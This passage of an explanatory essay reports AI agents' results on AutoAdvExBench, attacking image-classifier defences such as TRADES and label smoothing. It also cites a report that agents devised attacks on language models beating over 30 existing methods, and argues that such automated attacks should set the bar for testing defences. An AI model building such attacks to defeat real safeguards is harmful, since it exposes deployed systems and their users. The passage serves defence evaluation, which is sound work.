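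AI agents could make such attacks routine. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from research code and 24 from a teaching course, and asked them to write attacks. The defences include defensive distillation, ALP, label smoothing and TRADES. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its clean value. The best agent on the research code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11 of the 51. The best on the course material, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 18 of the 24.

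The agents worked in four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, applying FGSM, and extending that to PGD. On the research code, the best agent got 31 defences through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last, so many failures were ordinary programming problems. But the agent never found a fix when the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, which is the failure that label smoothing and logit squeezing produce. Giving the agents the published paper that had broken a defence did not help them significantly.

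A low success rate on this benchmark does not mean that the agents are weak against the remaining defences. To count as a success against the TRADES network, an attack had to reduce accuracy to 42.7%, half the clean accuracy of 85.4%. No known attack would have met that threshold, since AutoAttack left Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network with 53.08%. The agents reduced accuracy to 57.2%, about four points short of AutoAttack. In early 2025, an agent's failure to break a new defence would have been poor evidence that the defence was robust.

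Newer models have since overtaken the ones those agents used. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that such automated attack research should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

A new logit penalty on an image classifier needs much more than a table of PGD results to meet that standard. AutoAttack and transferred examples from an undefended copy take little effort to run, so they come first. A person or an agent with time to try many versions then tunes an attack based on those results. The final score counts only the images that withstand every attack. The researchers also have to release the weights of the network behind the headline figure, because otherwise others can only attack a copy, as happened with logit squeezing.
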